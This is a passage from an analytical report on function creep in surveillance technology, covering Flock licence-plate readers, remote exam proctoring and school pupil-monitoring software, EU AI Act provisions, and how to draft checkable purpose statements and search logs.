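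Some agencies have policies against using plate readers to monitor protected political activity. When a single officer ignores such a policy, it is individual misuse. Repeated searches like Tulsa's look more like a practice the department accepted, although the log doesn't show whether commanders knew about them.

### The search for a woman in Texas

On 9 May 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered the previous week on 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a full month on 83,345. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington, which protect access to abortion.

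After 404 Media reported the second search later that month, Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies were trying to get her to a hospital. Flock said police were looking for her as a missing person and had never investigated her for a crime. If that was right, the search served one of the purposes towns buy these cameras for.

Records that EFF published in October contradict much of this account. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman's partner had reported the abortion more than two weeks after it happened, and deputies had collected evidence of it from him. They asked the district attorney's office about charging her and learned that state law didn't allow it. The Flock searches carried the case number of this investigation.

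The sergeant gave a different reason in a report written on 5 June, after the press coverage. He wrote that officers had found a large amount of blood, and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. The detective's affidavit mentions no blood. The woman later reported that her partner had assaulted her, and prosecutors charged him. The sergeant may have been worried about her safety, but the affidavit contradicts the claim that she was never under investigation. Flock still relied on the sheriff's account again in 2026, calling the facts "ambiguous at best".

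Whatever the sergeant's motive, a town in Washington could provide camera data for an abortion investigation in Texas without anyone in the town approving it. A shared network has no single set of permitted purposes, because each agency searches the same data under its own state's laws. Flock responded from June 2025 by blocking searches with immigration or reproductive-health terms from reaching cameras in certain states, though an officer could presumably have avoided the block by typing "investigation" instead.

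### New capabilities

The network has also gained functions beyond reading plates. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes software that lets users search in ordinary language for a vehicle or a person, such as a "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Flock says the plate-reader system doesn't recognise faces. The company also sells drones that can fly to the site of an alert and a product called Nova that combines plate records with police files, jail records and public information.

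Flock's Raven microphones were sold mainly for detecting gunshots. In October 2025, the company announced that they would also listen for human distress, including screaming. After criticism, it removed the word "screaming" from its marketing but continued to develop the feature, according to EFF.

Flock added a feature called "Convoy" that identifies vehicles travelling together, which could help police investigate organised theft. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used it in searches for which they gave a slur for Romani people as the reason.

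Local officials may not know what they are buying. In April 2026, a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether Flock's system could produce a heat map of where a vehicle had been. A company executive said no, and the council approved a contract. The next day the council learned otherwise and withdrew its approval, as Marlow and Stanley recount. Flock then acknowledged that the system can map where cameras have photographed a vehicle over up to a month, but called the dispute "a minor nuance". The company argues that its cameras take isolated pictures and can't track anyone's whole movements, and says that more than 30 courts have agreed. A map of isolated sightings shows less than continuous tracking would, but over a month it could still reveal where someone regularly goes.

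One response is to limit what the system collects and keeps. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a bill under consideration in Wyoming that would let cameras capture only plates and require deletion within three minutes unless a plate was relevant to an investigation or a violation. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), Flock's chief executive recommended a milder limit, with agencies keeping data for seven days. Under that limit, the second Texas search could not have gone back a month. Shorter retention restricts every search, including those for stolen cars.

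### Crimes solved and local control

Police have good reasons to want these cameras. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* credits Flock with helping police clear 134 cases in 2025 (92 of them by arrest), recover 87 stolen vehicles and find six missing people. Flock told Axios that it had aided about a million investigations nationwide and helped find about 10,000 missing people in a year. Its page on ICE, updated in October 2026, mentions more than 2,000 people reunited with their families. The 10,000 and 2,000 figures may count different things. Raleigh's figures are easier to interpret, but they don't show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras.

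These benefits don't obviously depend on sharing every camera's data nationwide. Criminals do cross jurisdictions, as Flock points out, but EFF found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks without reason to think a vehicle has left the region. Police in Olympia and Mount Vernon, Washington, shared their data only within the state, and UWCHR found no searches by Border Patrol, or by others for immigration purposes, in the two departments' logs. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a town can keep its cameras and avoid much of the exposure to such searches.

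The company also argues that each community should decide for itself. Flock's spokeswoman told Security Systems News that in some places public safety "may mean enforcing immigration violations", while in others this is legally or socially unacceptable. This fits the idea that an openly agreed use isn't function creep, but a town could make that choice only if it knew who had access, and Renton evidently didn't. Even a town that understood its settings had little control over why another agency searched its data. The ACLU (2025) also found that Flock's default contract in Massachusetts let the company share data for "investigative purposes" despite a department's own restrictions.

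### Who read the logs

Most of these uses were visible in the logs months before the public heard of them. Searches labelled "immigration" began in early 2025, and a national search left an entry in the Network Audit of every agency it reached. Thousands of agencies therefore had some of the evidence, but it became public only in May, through a records request to Danville. Border Patrol's searches began that month, and a Colorado news outlet discovered its access in August. The protest searches went back to February, and EFF reported them in November. The Texas search became public within weeks because 404 Media was already examining Flock's logs.

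Some departments had apparently never reviewed any audits. When UWCHR asked for them, Sedro-Woolley replied that it had no records because it had not run any audits. Five other cities refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that the reports were not public records because the cities hadn't reviewed them. According to Techdirt, however, police in Lynnwood learned soon after starting their programme in June 2025 that a nationwide search feature gave wider access than they had authorised, and worked with Flock to disable it.

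In September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police agencies to audit their searches every month. But in December 2025, Flock had begun masking sensitive fields in Network Audits to protect officers and active investigations from exposure through public records requests. Outsiders had found the immigration, protest and abortion searches through such requests, so they may find less in future.

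## Exam proctoring and monitoring of pupils' devices

Remote proctoring software monitors people taking exams at home, to catch or deter cheating. Pupil-monitoring software scans what children write and view on school accounts and devices, and districts usually present it as a safety measure. Both can undergo function creep even if they scan for the same things for years, because schools and police can change how they respond to alerts. With licence-plate readers, the main change was in what officers searched for.

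### How proctoring software produces a flag

Proctorio, ExamSoft and Respondus are well-known suppliers of proctoring software. Depending on the settings an institution chooses, this software can record a student's webcam, microphone and screen, block other programs and websites, and ask the student to sweep the camera around the room. Some products also log keystrokes, mouse movements, and copying and pasting.

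Proctoring software can flag an exam when it loses the student's face, detects a second face, sees the student turn away from the screen, or picks up a voice. Proctorio compares each student's behaviour with that of others taking the same exam and combines the differences into a suspicion level, using settings the instructor can adjust. Respondus Monitor ranks recordings by how urgently an instructor should review them. Both companies stress that a person decides whether anyone cheated.

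A proctoring score measures how unusual a student's behaviour is, but students may look away or talk during an exam for innocent reasons. If cheating were rare, even fairly accurate software would flag more honest students than cheaters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software flags 80% of the cheaters and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 cheaters and 98 honest students, so about one in seven flagged students would have cheated.

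California used ExamSoft to hold its October 2020 bar exam online. The process flagged about a third of the roughly 9,000 candidates, and the examiners cleared most of those flagged on review. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans et al., 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in which 30 students took a test and six of them were asked to cheat. Proctorio flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. This was a small test of a single product, but it gives little reason to trust the absence of a flag either.

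Some students with dark skin have had to shine a lamp on their faces before proctoring software would detect them. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) studied 357 students at an American university. The software was more likely to flag students with darker skin for review, and much more likely to flag women with the darkest skin than other groups. Failed face detection is a plausible cause, but the difference in flagging doesn't prove it.

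Discrimination can be hard to prove in an individual case. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the proctoring software Proctorio had trouble detecting her face because she is Black. In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination and asked her university to rebut it. In October 2023 the institute decided that the university had done so, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

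### Room scans and the *Ogletree* ruling

Remote proctoring predates the pandemic. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio noted that the university already offered online courses and had ways of policing remote tests. When campuses closed in 2020, many students could take exams only at home, and more institutions adopted proctoring software.

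Many schools still used remote proctoring after they reopened. In the summer of 2024, 35% of 1,006 American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said their school used it, according to *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit. Of 1,028 parents, 61% were concerned about proctoring, more than were concerned about any other academic technology in the survey. The declared purpose was still to prevent cheating, but the emergency that had justified watching students in their bedrooms was over.

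Aaron Ogletree, a student at Cleveland State, a public university in Ohio, sued over a scan of his bedroom. In February 2021, two hours before a remote chemistry exam, a test administrator told him he would have to scan the room with his webcam. According to Campus Safety's *Cleveland State Violated Student's Fourth Amendment Right, Judge Rules*, he objected because he had tax documents there, but complied to avoid a failing grade. He said health problems prevented him from taking the exam in person. According to his lawsuit, other students could see the scans, and an outside company stored the recordings.

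Higher Ed Dive reported that the university's proctoring tools came with prerecorded instructions telling students to scan their rooms. The university's written policies neither required nor recommended these scans, so anyone who checked only the policies would have missed the practice.

In August 2022, Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled that the scan violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. He reasoned that the amendment's protection of the home also covers "a visual intrusion conducted through remote technology". In December he permanently barred the university from making Ogletree scan his room for online exams. He declined to extend the order to other students, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cleveland State Student Wins Court Ban on Dorm Room Exam Scans* (2022).

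The university had appealed in September. PacerMonitor, a court-records service, lists the appeal as terminated on 4 December 2023, which could mean a decision, a dismissal or a settlement. Even if the ruling stands, its reach is narrow because the order protects one student, a district court's reasoning doesn't bind other judges, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to private universities.

### From web filters to police contact

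American schools first monitored pupils' internet use mainly to block unsuitable pages. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that receive certain federal discounts to filter obscene images and monitor what minors do online. Companies later began scanning pupils' writing for signs of danger. GoGuardian and Securly, for example, sell both web filters and tools that look for suicide risk.

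The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced the monitoring software Gaggle in 2023 to scan pupils' emails and online accounts for words such as "suicide", "bomb" and "gun". It also checks pictures, videos and attachments, using AI and human moderators, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025).

An adult has to decide how to respond to an alert about a child, whereas a filter can block a page on its own. The response can become harsher while the software stays the same. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a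 cell (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the product as intended, which was to find early warning signs and intervene before a problem reached the police. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Although the legislature made this change openly, families who had accepted monitoring as a way to get help for children may not have realised that the same software could now lead directly to a child's arrest.

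Alerts about a child's mental health can also have serious consequences. Lurye found that the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these children may have been in serious danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many remember such hospitalisations as traumatic.

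### What teachers report

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) found that 81% of teachers said their school used monitoring software. Teachers, parents and students largely thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 78% of 897 teachers at schools with monitoring said the software had flagged pupils for discipline, 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor or another qualified adult, and 44% said it had led to police contacting pupils. When asked what the monitoring was for, 70% mentioned finding breaches of disciplinary rules and 47% mentioned finding pupils in a mental health crisis.

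These figures don't prove that suicide-prevention software turned into a disciplinary tool. CDT's definition of monitoring includes software that shows teachers what is on pupils' screens, which was presumably always used partly to catch pupils misbehaving in class. The survey also asked whether something had happened to any student at the school, so one arrest could lead every teacher there to answer yes. The percentages therefore don't show how often an alert ends in discipline or police contact.

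The share of teachers reporting police contact has since fallen, to 38% in 2023 and 24% in 2024, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2025). From 2023 to 2024, the share saying that police or other public safety officials received after-hours alerts also fell by nine percentage points, to 23%. These declines are evidence that consequences don't always become more severe.

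Other extensions have lasted. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* surveyed 806 teachers, 1,030 students and 1,018 parents in the summer of 2025. Of the 716 teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it ran outside school hours and 29% said it covered students' personal devices. Among all teachers, 89% said their school monitored students, but only 50% of parents said so. Parents who don't know about monitoring can't have agreed to it or to its extension outside school hours.

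Some schools now also use activity monitoring software to detect cheating with generative AI. Laird and colleagues found that 37% of teachers said in 2024 that their school did this. A school that bought its software before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is unlikely to have told parents about this use at the time.

Monitoring can harm pupils even if nobody disciplines them. In the same survey, 12% of students at monitored schools said that someone had revealed their sexual orientation or gender identity, or another student's, as a result of the monitoring. The figure had been 19% a year earlier.

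### Counting alerts in Lawrence and elsewhere

Companies closely guard their false-alarm rates, so most public figures come from districts' own records. The Lawrence school district received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, and Lurye reported that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms caused by homework. Gaggle also flagged photographs by students in one class as nudity and deleted them, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Backup copies showed that the software was wrong. The district later changed its settings to reduce false alerts.

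The number of alerts depends heavily on the settings and on what a district counts. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that in one year Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, but its safety programme received only about 125 alerts a year. The Polk figure may include only alerts that staff considered serious enough to pass on, so the difference doesn't show that pupils in Polk were much safer or that Vancouver's software was much worse.

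### The lawsuit by students in Lawrence

Student journalists at Lawrence High School objected to Gaggle partly because it could expose their confidential reporting materials. In April 2024, administrators agreed to exempt them, but the students say the district never honoured the agreement. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

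During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without a school board vote or an announcement. Its lawyers then argued that the case should end because the district no longer used Gaggle. Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026, writing that apart from the switch the defendants had not "ceased or altered their challenged behavior". The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she let the constitutional claims against the district continue. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, since the district no longer monitored them. This makes such cases difficult to bring, because pupils may leave school before a court decides.

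The students had also asked for records about the change of software. The district first tried to charge them almost $13,000, then missed the legal deadline to respond. In June, Vratil found that the district hadn't acted in good faith, and in July she ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the main case was still open at the end of September 2026, with a jury trial scheduled for January 2027. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

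### Do the tools save lives?

Schools defend monitoring mainly by arguing that it has saved lives. Lawrence officials say their system detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Lightspeed Systems, which sells a rival product, argues that alerts help understaffed schools notice bullying, self-harm and abuse early. A counsellor in Vancouver says even a false alarm can be useful because it gives her a reason to meet a pupil she might not otherwise know.

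These claims deserve to be taken seriously, because a teenager might write about suicide in a document and tell nobody, and an adult who finds out that night could help. If Lawrence's software prevented even one death, many parents would accept hundreds of mistaken alerts about homework.

The evidence for this is weak, however. WUSF (2025) notes that there is little public data on how often alerts are false or how many students suffer lasting effects from interventions. In a RAND study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, school staff described at-risk pupils whom they would otherwise have missed, but Ayer and colleagues (2023) found little evidence on how accurate the alerts were or whether they prevented suicides.

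The claim that monitoring saves lives is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows what would have happened without the alerts. A pupil who writes about suicide and survives might have survived anyway, or a friend might have told a teacher. A better study would compare self-harm in districts that adopted monitoring at different times. It would need many districts, because suicides are rare. It would also have to count the harm from unnecessary police visits and hospital stays.

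### How EU law treats these tools

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidelines published that month apply the ban to online exams. A university may use eye-tracking software to see where a student is looking, but not to detect anxiety or emotional arousal. A supplier could therefore turn a permitted product into a prohibited one by adding emotion detection in a software update.

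The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. Software that finds signs of distress in the words of a pupil's essay falls outside the ban, even though it may reveal just as much about the pupil's state of mind.

The Act also classes AI systems that detect prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk. From December 2027, their providers and deployers will have to meet requirements that include human oversight and record-keeping. The category is limited to tests, so it doesn't cover software that scans pupils' chats and homework for threats.

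The GDPR already applies to both kinds of tool, but a court and a regulator have reached different conclusions about proctoring. In 2020 a Dutch court allowed the University of Amsterdam to use Proctorio during the pandemic. In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 over its use of Respondus, partly because the university had no valid legal basis for processing students' biometric data. Consent is a poor legal basis for proctoring because a student who needs to pass an exam can't easily refuse.

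### Recording what happens after an alert

A change in what happened to pupils after an alert would probably have been the earliest sign of heavier consequences. A school could record whether each alert led to no action, a conversation with the pupil or family, a referral to a counsellor, discipline, police contact or hospitalisation, and compare the shares each term. If discipline began to outnumber counselling in a district that had bought the software to prevent suicide, the records would show this within a term or two, even if the number of alerts and the software's settings hadn't changed.

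Schools could do the same for proctoring by recording how many flags reviewers dismiss and how many lead to a penalty. If reviewers dismissed nearly all flags one term and upheld half the next, either cheating had increased or reviewers had begun to treat a flag as proof. Someone would have to read a sample of cases to find out which. A rise in police referrals would need the same check, since it might reflect more serious threats or a new reporting law.

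Lawrence already recorded which alerts its officials considered non-issues, and CDT's 2022 survey suggested that discipline was a more widespread outcome than counselling. But the software's records may end when a school passes an alert to someone else, and the district would then have to get the outcome from the police or the family. This is at least partly possible, since Polk County's figure of 72 hospitalisations is public because officers reported it at school board meetings.

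## Writing a purpose that can be checked

To detect function creep, an organisation needs a declared purpose specific enough that some uses clearly fall outside it. If a school district declared only "student safety" as its software's purpose, it could defend both counselling and discipline as intended uses, so a shift from counselling to discipline would not clearly count as creep.

### What the statement has to settle

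A purpose is checkable if two reviewers with the same records would usually agree on whether a particular use fits it. The statement therefore has to settle:

- who may use the system
- about whom
- with which data
- to answer which question
- with what permitted consequences
- for how long
- what is excluded

Most of these items correspond to a route to function creep. For example, if the statement doesn't name the users, nobody can cite it when another agency gets access. The time limit should cover both how long the organisation keeps the data and when the permission lapses unless someone renews it.

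The statement should list excluded uses, even though any use it doesn't permit is already outside it, because people can often argue that a permitted purpose implies a new use. That argument is harder to make about a use the organisation has ruled out by name. The list should therefore concentrate on uses that somebody is likely to want.

### Rewriting a vague clause for a town's plate readers

In August 2023, police in San Rafael, California, asked the city council to approve 19 Flock cameras. Department policy allowed the use of plate-reader data "for law enforcement purposes only", which could cover anything from a kidnapping to an unpaid fine. *Automated License Plate Readers* (Eberle, 2023) listed more specific limits for the council. The department shared data only with police and prosecutors in California, and not for federal immigration enforcement. An agency requesting data had to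 give its name, the name of the person asking and the intended purpose. Flock would delete the data after 30 days.

The table turns the vague phrase into a first draft for an imaginary town, borrowing several of San Rafael's limits.

| Item | What the town could write | Where a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Town officers and dispatchers with personal accounts. Agencies in the same state may ask for a search, naming the person and the purpose. | Account list, sharing settings, requests |
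| Vehicles | Those reported stolen, or linked to a missing person or to a suspect in an open investigation of an offence on the attached list. | Case number and offence |
| Data | Plate, make, colour, time and place from the town's 19 cameras. Hot lists only for stolen vehicles, missing people and suspects in listed offences. | Hot-list settings, enabled features, data links |
| Question | Where was this vehicle between two stated dates? | Search type and date range |
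| Consequences | Officers may follow up a sighting, or stop a vehicle once a dispatcher confirms the alert. They may not arrest anyone on a sighting alone. | Dispatch records and case files |
| Duration | Deletion after 30 days unless an officer saves a record for a case. The permission ends after two years. | Deletion and export records, renewal date |
| Exclusions | Immigration enforcement, reproductive health care, monitoring of protests, traffic planning, checks on town employees. | Stated reasons and settings |

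It helps to test a draft like this on searches that police have run. The Texas sheriff's office's search for a woman who had had an abortion would break the limit on users in Washington or Illinois, because the office was in another state. The search might have met the limit on vehicles if the sergeant had typed "missing person" as the reason, so in this case restricting users protects people better than restricting reasons.

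The draft would block Tempe's apparent search for any red vehicle because it didn't start from a particular car. But it would also block a search for a red car that a witness saw leaving a robbery. To allow that search, the town would need to add another permitted question, such as which vehicles of a given description passed within an hour of a listed offence. A ban on "monitoring of protests" might also block searches like the one police in Wichita made after a tip that someone planned to harm protesters. The town could instead exclude searches that target people because they attended a protest.

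The statement also has to match the software's settings. San Rafael ruled out sharing with agencies outside California, but the order form attached to Eberle's report listed nationwide look-up among the package's features. Flock later made sharing reciprocal, so using that feature would have broken the policy. A good exclusion names the setting that must stay off, so that a reviewer can check it in minutes.

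### Why a technical description misses creep

An organisation might prefer to describe its system in technical terms because engineers can verify them. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) considers when an AI system still counts as the same system as its provider keeps updating it, and distinguishes three kinds of function. A techno-function is the system's core technical operation, a use-function is what the system lets people do, and a social function is the role it comes to play in society. ChatGPT's techno-function is to generate text from prompts, but its social function could be to act as a "virtual therapist".

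A plate reader's techno-function is to turn photographs of passing cars into searchable records, and its use-function is to show where a vehicle has been. In 2025, police began using Flock's network to help with deportations. This changed the social function but did not require a change to the other two, so a technical description would have remained accurate. The same could happen with a system whose techno-function is "to predict individualized credit risk scores", an example from *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025). A bank could use the scores to decide on loans, and an employer could use them to reject job applicants.

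Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it keeps the same techno-function, must meet the same requirements (such as accuracy and fairness) and meets them to the same degree. A plate reader could pass this test even if its use changed greatly, unless the requirements limited its use. Ferrario accepts that the techno-function alone is not enough and recommends that providers document all three functions and list unintended uses. The paper's checklist covers the context of use, the target population and explicit exclusions, but not permitted consequences or an end date, perhaps because Ferrario designed it to compare systems rather than to detect function creep.

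### How Flock's permitted purpose widened

The statement of purpose can also change over time. Van Pelt compares two versions of Flock's contract language in *"Official Police Business Only" Now Covers City Planning*, on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website critical of the company. The version dated July 2023 lets customers use the system "solely to facilitate gathering evidence that could be used in a criminal investigation". The version dated May 2025 allows any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose", with crime, investigations and "prevention of commercial harm" as examples.

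Contracts with local governments confirm that both wordings exist, but the change was less orderly than the comparison suggests. Flock's undated *Government Agency Agreement* with San José contains almost exactly the narrow sentence, but its introductory clauses also give a wider purpose that includes crime awareness and prevention. San Rafael's contract, dated 22 June 2023, has only a wider law-enforcement wording, although it is a month older than van Pelt's narrow version. In December 2021, Flock's contract with Garner, North Carolina, limited use to crime awareness and prevention by police and to archiving evidence. The replacement contract, which the town signed in June 2023, gives no purpose in its introductory clauses or definitions. The introductory clauses end with the word "and", so a further clause may have been deleted.

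Flock's *Master Services Agreement* (2025) with Collin County, Texas, from a November 2025 agenda, defines "Permitted Purpose" twice. The opening clauses limit it to crime, investigations and evidence for law enforcement, whereas the list of definitions uses the broad public safety or business wording. The difference matters because Flock can suspend a customer for using the service for any purpose that isn't permitted. The list covers terms "not otherwise defined herein", which favours the narrow meaning, but a customer who wanted the broad one could argue that the list's definition is more detailed.

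Van Pelt's claim that Flock had cut the investigative language "entirely" is too strong, since some of it survived in Collin County, but the wording did become broader. In December 2025, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Politico that under its contracts the products "can only be used for criminal investigations". That fits San José's narrow clause but not Collin County's broad definition. The company may have had an innocent reason for the change, such as wanting one template for police and private businesses.

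A purpose's wording determines what a reviewer can object to. In December 2025, Flock introduced a menu of search reasons that included "City Planning/Traffic Analysis". A search for that reason looks like a breach of San José's narrow clause, but under the broad definition a town could argue that studying traffic serves public safety. Traffic planning may well be a good use of the cameras, but the broader wording allows it to begin without anyone having to make that case.

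### "Intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use in the provider's documents. The intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Ferrario explains that a high-risk system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment if someone changes its intended purpose in a way that the initial assessment didn't foresee.

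Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider if it makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, or if it substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. Suppose an employer buys a face-recognition gate that only confirms workers' identities, which the Act doesn't class as high-risk. If the employer then uses the gate's AI to evaluate workers' behaviour, that use is high-risk, and the employer takes on a provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the assessment. The original vendor must help unless it clearly told customers not to turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors therefore have a reason to write narrow purposes, although Flock's template became broader.

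The rule doesn't cover a move between two uses that are both outside the high-risk categories. An ordinary plate reader probably falls outside them, because the police uses the Act lists, such as profiling people during an investigation, don't include tracing vehicles. A European town that switched from looking for stolen cars to collecting parking fines would probably remain a deployer. Also, the baseline is the provider's description, which may permit far more than the town told its residents.

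The Act's logging and monitoring duties would help with some forms of creep. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't generally require a log to include the user's reason, and six months of records can't show a gradual change over two years. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, mainly to check that they still meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A system can meet these requirements while its deployer uses it for a new purpose.

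These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including those in policing, education and employment. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which is now law, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act has a more basic problem, because it tacitly assumes that people can define a system's limits at deployment and that its risks will stay fairly stable. These assumptions work less well for AI agents, which can choose their own steps and tools as they pursue a goal.

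### Where to record the purpose

A model card is a short document in which a developer lists a model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Anyone who adopts the model can see what its developer intended, but the developer writes the card without knowing who will deploy the model. The developer of a face-recognition model can list inferring emotions as out of scope, for example, but can't specify which officers in a town may run a search.

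Impact assessments are a better place for the full statement, because the deployer writes them about a particular deployment. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some private ones will have to carry out an assessment before first using many high-risk systems. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks to those people and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also update the assessment when these details change. The assessment covers most of what a checkable purpose needs, but the organisation is assessing its own project and doesn't have to publish the whole document.

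Public inventories list the AI systems that government bodies use. US federal agencies publish one each year, and Amsterdam and Helsinki have kept online registers since 2020. Entries are usually too short for a reviewer to judge an individual search against, but outsiders can compare them with the previous year's. The EU's database of high-risk systems will be less useful for checking police systems, because law-enforcement entries will go into a non-public section.

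An organisation could keep the full statement in its impact assessment, repeat the same words in its contract and policy, and link to them from a public inventory. Different wording would invite disputes about which version applies, as the two definitions in Collin County's contract already do.

### Narrow statements need exceptions

No list of permitted uses will anticipate every case. Suppose the town's list of offences omits hit-and-runs, and a driver kills a cyclist and flees. Officers could decline to search, which few residents would want, or they could search and break the rule. They could also record the search under a listed offence, which would be worst for detection because the log entry would look normal. If such cases were common, a reviewer would struggle to distinguish function creep from a badly drafted list.

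A broad statement avoids these problems but leaves almost no function creep to detect. To flag a search under Collin County's broad definition, a reviewer would have to show that it was illegal or that it served neither public safety nor business. Almost all searches would pass that test, including many that would surprise the people who approved the cameras.

A narrow statement with a procedure for exceptions seems better than either. A supervisor could approve a search outside the list for a single case, and the officer would label it as an exception and explain it. The town could then count the exceptions. One hit-and-run search a year might need no response, but if there were forty, the town should either add the offence openly or stop the searches. Singapore's 2021 law was stricter, with seven categories of offence that only Parliament could extend. That makes any widening public, but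 it leaves no room for a serious case that legislators forgot.

### Keeping dated versions

Versions of a purpose can be compared only if someone has kept them. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Trojan Contracts* (2025) compares Flock's terms from October 2024 with those of 19 December 2025, but can't rule out versions in between that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, didn't save. Flock posted the December terms on a web page it could change at will, and it changed them again on 16 February 2026, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *The Deal has been Altered Further* (2026). ACLU of Oregon (2026) counted at least four changes in the seven months up to the February version, including the removal of a promise not to sell customers' data.

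Flock restored that promise in August 2026 and said it had never sold such data. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) explained that the new terms applied to customers whose contracts referred to the online version, while customers with a fixed, signed agreement kept their old terms. A town that wants a stable baseline should therefore attach the full text to its contract instead of linking to it. San José's agreement requires both parties to sign any modification. It still lets Flock change the platform at its sole discretion, so a town would also need a dated list of the features it has enabled.

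Every amendment to the purpose should have a version number, a date, the old and new wording, a reason and the approver's name. It should also state whether it covers data the organisation has already collected, since people may have accepted the cameras under the earlier terms. City of Everett's *Flock Group Inc. 6/7/2024* (2024), a contract record from Washington State, shows that some of this takes little effort. It dates the council's approval to 29 May 2024 and links to an amendment dated 26 February 2025.

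A reviewer should judge each use against the version of the purpose statement in force at the time, because otherwise a later amendment could make an earlier breach look permitted. But small amendments can add up, so once a year someone should compare the current text with the original and ask the people who approve amendments to consider the total change.

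## Recording a reason for every use

A reviewer can compare a system's use with its declared purpose only if the reason for each use is recorded. The usual method is purpose logging, recording a stated reason with each use. Willamette Week (2026) reported that an Oregon law, in effect since 31 March 2026, requires officers using licence-plate readers to log when and why they search. But a stated reason is only the user's claim, and a reviewer needs other information to test it.

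### What the log must hold

| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| User | Ask the person about the search, and group all their searches |
| Time | Compare the search with shifts, case dates and events such as protests |
| Target | Find repeated searches for the same vehicle |
| Reach | See whose cameras the search covered, and whether it needed that many |
| Stated reason | Compare the search with the declared purpose |
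| Case reference | Compare the reason with a separate record |
| Result | See what the user learned |
| Follow-up | See what happened next, such as a stop, an arrest or a transfer of data |

Flock's full log had the first six fields but no columns for the result or the follow-up, judging by the column headings reproduced in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025). Even a row that looks complete may not explain the search. In one entry from November 2025, the US Postal Inspection Service searched a week of records from 54,164 devices in 3,241 networks and gave the number 4238996 as both the reason and the case reference. Someone at the service could presumably look up that number, but a town whose cameras the search covered could not tell why the search was made.

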